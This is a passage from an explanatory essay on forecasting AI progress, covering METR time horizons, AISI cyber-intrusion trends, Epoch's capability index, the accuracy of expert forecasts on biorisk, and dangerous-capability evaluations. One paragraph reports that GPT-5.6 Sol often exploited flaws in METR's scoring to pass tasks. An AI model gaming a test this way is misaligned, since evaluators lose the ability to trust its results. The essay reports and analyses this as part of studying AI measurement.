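where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the model completes tasks of length *h* half the time, tasks a quarter as long 80% of the time, and tasks ten times as long about 9% of the time. The chance of success on very long tasks is therefore small but not zero, which matters if an attacker can make many attempts.

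A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

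METR's chart of these horizons became famous because the leading models fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. The estimated doubling time depended on the period measured. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

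### One starting point, three forecasts

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new figures lay within the old margins of error, though those margins were wide. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose from 137 minutes to 214. On the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes.

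If the horizon starts at *h*<sub>0</sub> and doubles every *T* days, it reaches *h*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*d*/*T*</sup> after *d* days. A forecaster at the time could have defended several values of *T*. The doubling time since 2019 was close to 207 days, and METR's January figures gave 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The table uses each of these three values to project forward from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, and compares the results with METR's later measurements.

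| Model or date in 2026 | Forecast if *T* = 207 days | Forecast if *T* = 131 days | Forecast if *T* = 89 days | METR's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | 7 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 8 hours | 11 hours | 15 hours | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | 11 hours | 17 hours | 29 hours | 11 to over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 14 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | About a work week, on new tasks |
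| One year on, November | 18 hours | 37 hours | 91.5 hours | None |

After a year, the fastest forecast is five times the slowest, although all three start from the same model and extend the same kind of curve. The starting point was also too high. In March 2026, METR cut its recent estimates by up to 20% after correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction would lower all three forecasts by the same proportion, so the fastest would still be five times the slowest.

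The reading for GPT-6 Astra is the most useful check because METR had added harder tasks by then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models including Astra could finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon had doubled about every 97 days since Claude Opus 4.5. That is near the fast end of the forecasts, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

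A forecast based on the original paper's seven-month doubling time would have been right about exponential growth but much too low. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes in April 2025. Doubling that every seven months gives about 10 hours for September 2026, 17 months later, which is a quarter of the figure for Astra.

### When the test runs out of long tasks

The earlier readings in the table were too imprecise to show which rate was right. Fitting such a curve requires some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. When the model completes nearly all of them, many different horizons fit the results about equally well. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. All three forecasts for February lie inside that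 range. David Rein of METR has also stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

In May 2026, just after Claude Mythos Preview measured "at least 16 hours", METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The result was higher than even the fastest forecast, but it could not show by how much, or whether progress had suddenly accelerated.

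Cheating made the next measurement even less reliable. METR normally marks an attempt as a failure if the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, which GPT-5.6 Sol did unusually often. Its horizon was about 11 hours with those attempts marked as failures and over 270 hours with them marked as successes. Neither figure is a sound estimate, because METR can't tell from an attempt in which the agent cheated whether it could have done the task honestly.

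The 11-hour figure matches the slowest forecast for June, and the 270-hour figure is more than nine times the fastest. So for much of 2026, the best-known measure of AI progress could not show whether progress had returned to its old pace or accelerated dramatically. METR's November tasks extended the scale, but the update's title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks cost more to build, and METR must pay skilled people for days of work to find out how long each one takes.

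#### How sturdy is the trend itself?

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, though it often comes from a few attempts. An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by an amount typical of the differences between individuals, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Including people who failed the tasks, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

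An error that affects every model equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises one possible error of this kind, which is that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. This can't be checked without more data from METR.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released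 in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. Leading models thus crossed the easy stretch in those years, which may explain some of the apparent speed of progress.

### The same exercise for computer intrusion

The UK's AISI also measures time horizons, at an 80% success rate, for cybersecurity tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. AISI revised its estimate of the trend within three months, so its record is a small test of how reliable such trends are.

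In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government repeated when it announced the institute's first report on AI trends. By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both performed well above either trend. In May, AISI reported that it did not know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

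AISI had checked that its February estimate did not depend on any one model. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it left out. This shows that the past points lie close to a line, but not that the next point will. AISI cautions that its curve is not a prediction.

AISI also had few long tasks on which to test the two models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. AISI normally keeps that limit low, at 2.5 million tokens per task, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

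That limit makes the trend a conservative guide to what an attacker could do. On its simulated company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would still improve with more. Newer models gain the most from a larger allowance, so a fixed limit increasingly understates what they can do. However, none of these tasks includes a defender trying to stop the intrusion.

As another check, AISI applied its method to METR's software results. From late 2024 onwards, this gave a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The two organisations' tests therefore showed a similar pace of progress up to early 2026, despite using different tasks. However, the tests share weaknesses, including a shortage of long tasks and a focus on work that a computer can score.

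### A steadier average

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. It gives each model a number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. All these numbers are fitted together to match the published scores as closely as possible. When leading models score near the maximum on one benchmark, harder ones still measure their progress, and a flaw in a single benchmark has less influence. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

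The index has moved more evenly than the time horizons. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch used data up to December 2025 to estimate that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. From GPT-5's 150, that rate gives 166 by the time of Astra's release, within a point of the actual result. (The forecast has a slight advantage, since the rate comes partly from models released after GPT-5.)

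Even this steady series has sped up once. Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, which makes the earlier rate roughly 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4 gives about 153 for September 2026, which is too low by 14 points, or nearly a year of progress at the newer pace. The speedup came around the time that developers began to rely on reasoning and reinforcement learning, which a trend based on earlier models could not have reflected.

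The index and the time horizon largely agree on the recent pace of progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months. This agreement makes the estimated pace on tests more credible, but a general index can't give the chance that a model will manage any particular task.

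#### Has the line bent again?

All these forecasts assume that the drivers of progress will continue at their recent rate. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030, for example because data or energy run short. They also consider it plausible that progress will continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

The best evidence for an acceleration comes from Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they concluded progress there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the margin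 of error for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times. If Epoch's index began to rise twice as fast, the rule of thumb would imply that the time horizon doubles every two months.

Outsiders can do little to check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The cause matters because spending can't double indefinitely, whereas AI that improves AI research might keep accelerating it.

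Zvi adds that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. On public data, Epoch's index was still close to its earlier trend in September. Forecasters who rely on public models may therefore notice a change of pace only after it has begun. Assessing what a developer's own agents might do in a test, as in the attack on Hugging Face, also requires information about unreleased models.

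### From test scores to real work

Even an accurate forecast of a model's time horizon does not settle what the model could do outside the test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no information about this. METR's tasks mostly have an answer that a program can check, involve no other people, put little pressure on resources and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin also argues that the group of people METR timed was too small and too biased to provide a reliable scale.

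METR accepts much of the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work rather than a program checking one aspect of it. Its estimates of how long tasks take humans are also closer to the times of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project, who might finish a two-hour task much faster.

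In its November update, METR extended the exponential trend for software but also found that leading models still fell short on some work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

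OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work give a more direct comparison. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, the company estimated how often coding agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents still failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's tests indicated that leading models could succeed half the time on tasks of about 40 hours. Naam finds an even larger gap at an 80% success rate. He estimates that agents reached that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that forecasts based on METR's chart and Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times too high.

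These ratios reflect differences in measurement as well as ability. Someone at OpenAI who knows the code may do in an hour what takes METR's contractors most of a day, and Naam cites an estimate that this difference in familiarity alone could account for a factor of up to ten. Some real tasks are also ambiguous or impossible, and Naam makes a separate allowance for those. But a factor of ten is too small to explain a difference of more than thirtyfold, so forecasters should not read a 40-hour horizon as a prediction that an agent can replace an employee for a week.

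It is less clear whether real ability is growing as fast as the scores. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends imply. However, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. The length of task they completed around a third of the time more than doubled in those seven months. Agents may be improving quickly at completing long tasks some of the time, but slowly at completing short ones nearly every time. Occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but not for an employer, who needs reliability.

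### Averages, abilities and dates

Past trends have predicted broad averages fairly well over about a year. Extending Epoch's index from the summer of 2025 gave close to the right value, and forecasts that METR's horizon would keep growing exponentially got the direction right and the scale roughly right. The main risk to such forecasts is a new source of progress, such as reasoning in 2024, that isn't reflected in earlier data.

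Dates are harder to predict. Suppose a government wants to prepare for the first model with a time horizon of a month of work, about 167 hours. That is two doublings from the 40 hours of September 2026. The model would arrive in March 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and in November 2027 if it doubles every 207 days. If the human times behind the scale are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considers, the date moves by another four months in either direction, even at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Planning around a particular month would therefore be unsafe, but a plan that assumes the threshold will be crossed during 2027, possibly early in the year, would cover most of these cases.

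Particular abilities are even harder to predict, because they vary so much around the average. In OpenAI's figures for routine parts of its own work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

If an attack requires ten different skills, a model can't carry it out unaided until it is good enough at the one where it is weakest. A rising average score across the ten shows that the model is improving at some of them, but these may not include the weakest, so forecasters have to test that skill separately.

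## How accurate have expert forecasts been?

A trend line can only extend past measurements, but specialists can also allow for a training method still in development and estimate the chance of events that have no trend, such as a first epidemic caused with the help of AI. Researchers therefore ask panels of specialists for probabilities. They often put the same questions to *superforecasters*, people who predicted events unusually well in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Many of the dates in these forecasts have now passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

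### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Someone who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

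A single surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists recent failures, including a forecast from the summer of 2026 in which top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. That forecast has a poor Brier score of 0.90, but even when forecasters are well calibrated, one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen.

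Many surprises in the same direction are better evidence of a fault in forecasting than a single surprise. But AI abilities tend to improve together, so a forecaster who underestimates general progress will get many questions wrong at once. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts regard the underestimates of 2022 to 2026 as one correlated failure.

### Benchmark scores

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

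*AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts for June 2022 with the results on four benchmarks. The forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had given probability distributions, and both results fell in the far tails, so their forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Progress on video recognition was also somewhat faster than they expected. Progress was somewhat slower than expected on the fourth benchmark, the one most closely related to safety, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

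The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model and appeared on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. But the timing explains only part of the error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. Even with those four extra years, the group gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3%.

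A year later the forecasts were better. By June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, close to the middle of the range Steinhardt had published. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he judges that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly more accurate than he was across MATH and MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt suspects that experts do better when they write down numbers and have some incentive to be right than when they give opinions in casual conversation.

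The largest comparison of specialists and superforecasters from that period is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both did badly on AI and mathematics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If that year's gold-medal results count as a yes, those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1, even though the experts thought the event nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

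#### The forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began asking its readers to predict how AI would advance in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 421 participants' median answers with what happened.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
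| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
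| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021, partly because of good timing. OpenAI announced o3's results while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, already above the median that participants who answered before the announcement had forecast for the end of 2025, a year later. The final median of 40% looks so accurate partly because later participants knew about o3.

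Participants made their largest benchmark forecasting error on Cybench, a test of hacking skill and the benchmark most closely related to misuse. Some ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on such a test.

Forecasts of the wider effects were worse. Revenue, a rough measure of adoption, was almost double the forecast. An outdated starting figure explains part of the gap, but even from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic participants expected would have given only $19 billion. Public concern rose far less than forecast.

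Half of these participants expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they were not sceptical about AI. They were also self-selected, some did not work in AI, and most of those who did were early in their careers, so their record is weak evidence of how well experts in general forecast.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. A higher rating doesn't mean harm occurred. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards in 2025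 because tests could not rule out that a model would help beginners develop weapons.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

The best-known forecast that proved too fast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published it in April 2025. They expected coding agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were roughly on schedule. At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it places two years after publication would happen about 13 months late.

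This grade covers only the opening of the scenario, so it can't settle the central claim that automated research will sharply accelerate progress, which the scenario places later. The forecasters have since moved their own dates slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One of these dates is for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

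Metaculus forecasters also came to think their date for "weakly general AI" was too early, and moved it later between 2025 and 2026. To meet the question's definition, a single system must pass a demanding conversation test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge. A model could transform office work and still not qualify, perhaps because nobody had trained it on the game. The later date is therefore weak evidence that forecasters found general progress slower than they had expected.

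*2025 in AI predictions* collects public predictions about 2025, made during that year and the two years before it, and finds that they mostly overestimated progress. It adds that people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make notable predictions about it. Forecasters seem to expect too much progress if judged by famous predictions, but too little if judged only by the contests on mathematics.

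### Surveys about distant dates

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. In its 2016 survey, the median answer was that AI would write good high-school essays by 2026, which chatbots could arguably do by 2023. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, whereas respondents to a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060.

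The 2023 survey also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than their date for "every task", although an AI that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. It is too early to check either date, but answers that change so much with the wording of the question or within a year are a poor basis for planning.

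The Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began with 339 experts and also includes superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies had predicted.

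The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 round in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. AGI here meant AI that does better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute comments that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

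### Biological risk, wrong in both directions

The clearest case of a dangerous AI ability arriving earlier than forecast comes from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, summarised in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why experiments go wrong. Most expected it after 2030. Tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then showed that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

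Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which beginners attempted steps needed to make a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 people predicted before they saw the results.

| Group | Predicted success with the internet only | Predicted success with AI as well |
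|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help considerably more than it seemed to. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so chance could also explain much of the difference between them and the other groups.

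Forecasters underestimated how well a model would answer written questions about experiments, but overestimated how much a similar model would help an untrained person do laboratory work. So even a correct forecast of a test score can lead to a wrong estimate of harm.

Few forecasters greatly changed their view of the wider danger. Before the results, the median estimate was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

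### What conditional forecasts add

A *conditional forecast* gives the chance of one event, assuming another happens. It separates how soon models will gain an ability from how dangerous that ability would be. People who disagree about the date may still agree about the danger, and a government can then plan for the ability without knowing when it will arrive. Numerical risk models also need such estimates for steps that nobody can measure.

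In the 2025 biology study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the experts put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if models were protected against *jailbreaks* (ways of getting round a model's refusals) and companies were legally required to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

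Conditional forecasts can also expose inconsistent beliefs. If *w* is the chance that the condition comes true, the overall risk must equal

*w* × (risk if it does) + (1 − *w*) × (risk if it doesn't).

Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk if AI matches the virologists at 1.5%, can give AI at most a 20% chance of matching them, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The published figures are medians across many people, so they may not describe any one person's beliefs. But an expert who held both views and then learned that o3 had matched the virologists should have raised the overall estimate to 1.5%, unless other evidence suggested a lower risk.

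That doesn't seem to have happened. The survey by Parry and colleagues began after o3 had reached the virologists' level, and its median estimate was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. The two panels had different members, so the forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. But a conditional forecast is little use as a warning if people make a new estimate once the condition is met.

The second panel said its median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half the people with AI succeeded. But it predicted that only 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

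METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a similar pilot that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much several hypothetical results would change their expectations of faster AI progress and its effects on society.

Conditional forecasts don't establish causes. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy may help them win, so a Democratic win can be correlated with a bad economy even if the party's policies do no damage. Similarly, if AI matches virologists early, other AI abilities have probably advanced early too. Part of the extra risk may come from those other abilities, and restricting AI's help with virology wouldn't remove it.

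### Why forecasts of harm are hard to check

If no epidemic occurs in a given year, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% both get a Brier score close to zero. Even a century of records might not show which forecast was right, because the chance of a hundred years without an epidemic is about 74% at an annual risk of 0.3% and still about 22% at 1.5%. Policymakers can't wait that long, and the technology would change the risk in the meantime.

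The middle half of the estimates that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial and related questions gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the outbreak risk, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. That is a reason to lean slightly towards the lower figure, but skill at predicting an eight-week experiment may not carry over to epidemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 2022 tournament's questions about 2030 will help show whether people who are accurate over a few years are also accurate over five to eight, and whether they hold different views about long-term catastrophes.

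Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose governments respond to a warning about biological weapons by screening DNA orders, and no epidemic follows. The forecaster will look alarmist even if the warning prevented one. It helps to ask for separate forecasts with and without the safeguard, but only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored.

Experienced forecasters usually start with a *base rate*, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it for the case at hand. This works for elections, which happen often. For AI, Astral Codex Ten suggests that this method may do worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as scaling laws. Few past technologies resemble AI closely enough to supply a base rate, and there is no agreement on which ones do.

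Even a benchmark question can be ambiguous. Steinhardt's contest excluded calculators, and the record on the MATH benchmark without them was 69.6% at the 2023 deadline. Weeks later, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%. A forecaster who understood the technology well but overlooked the calculator rule could have been about 15 points off.

Questions about society are harder to word. LEAP asked its panel to choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and critics objected that answering depended on predicting other people's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report in response, according to a discussion on its *Introducing LEAP*.

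### AI systems as forecasters

AI could make forecasts cheaper and faster, and the evidence that it can match skilled people has strengthened quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from Metaculus. The models' Brier scores appeared to beat the human crowd's but were significantly worse than those of expert forecasters. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus also ran four quarterly contests between a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the human team won all four, with its largest lead in the final contest.

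Opinions differed widely on how long top human forecasters would keep their lead over AI. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future* that the statistician Nate Silver had given AI 10 to 15 years to match them, while the economist Tyler Cowen had given it one or two. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. A trend line in the institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had been fairly accurate, projecting parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

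The institute acknowledges a weakness in the claim of parity. The superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so they and the newest models have no questions in common, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard the questions were. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, made the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), when superforecasters still led clearly on questions taken from prediction markets. By July an AI system was slightly ahead on those too. In *Not So Fast*, the company called for a new contest, and the institute planned another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

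AI systems have also done well in live tournaments. On 5 September 2026, one won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict tests. But live tournaments avoid a flaw in many earlier claims about AI forecasting, which relied on questions whose answers were already public. A model may have seen the answer in training or found it in a search, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well.

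These results mostly concern elections, prices, conflicts and similar events within a few months. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to study the problem, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

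AI systems that make forecasts have underestimated AI progress, as people have. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing a system to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what faster progress would lead to. Someone who asks ten such systems about next year's models may get similar answers and take the agreement as evidence, even though all ten have made the same mistake.

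## Can tests before release show that a model is dangerous?

Once a model exists, its developer can test what it does instead of forecasting it. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* checks whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Companies run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety.

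The most direct way to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon would be to let them try, which nobody can responsibly do. Evaluators instead set a harmless task that needs a similar skill, and then have to argue that the result shows whether the model could help cause real harm.

### From a threat to a test

Evaluators start from a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of who could cause a harm and how. They look for the step where most people who tried would fail, because help with easier steps changes little. They then choose safe tasks that need the same skill and decide how much effort to put into *elicitation*, which means bringing out the model's full ability with prompts, tools or further training. Finally, they compare the score with a *capability threshold*, a level set in advance at which specified precautions are required.

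Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes one evaluation in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Anthropic imagines a well-funded team that wants to build a new kind of biological or chemical weapon but lacks one of the few world-leading specialists the project would need. A model crosses the threshold, called CB-2, if it can replace that specialist throughout the project.

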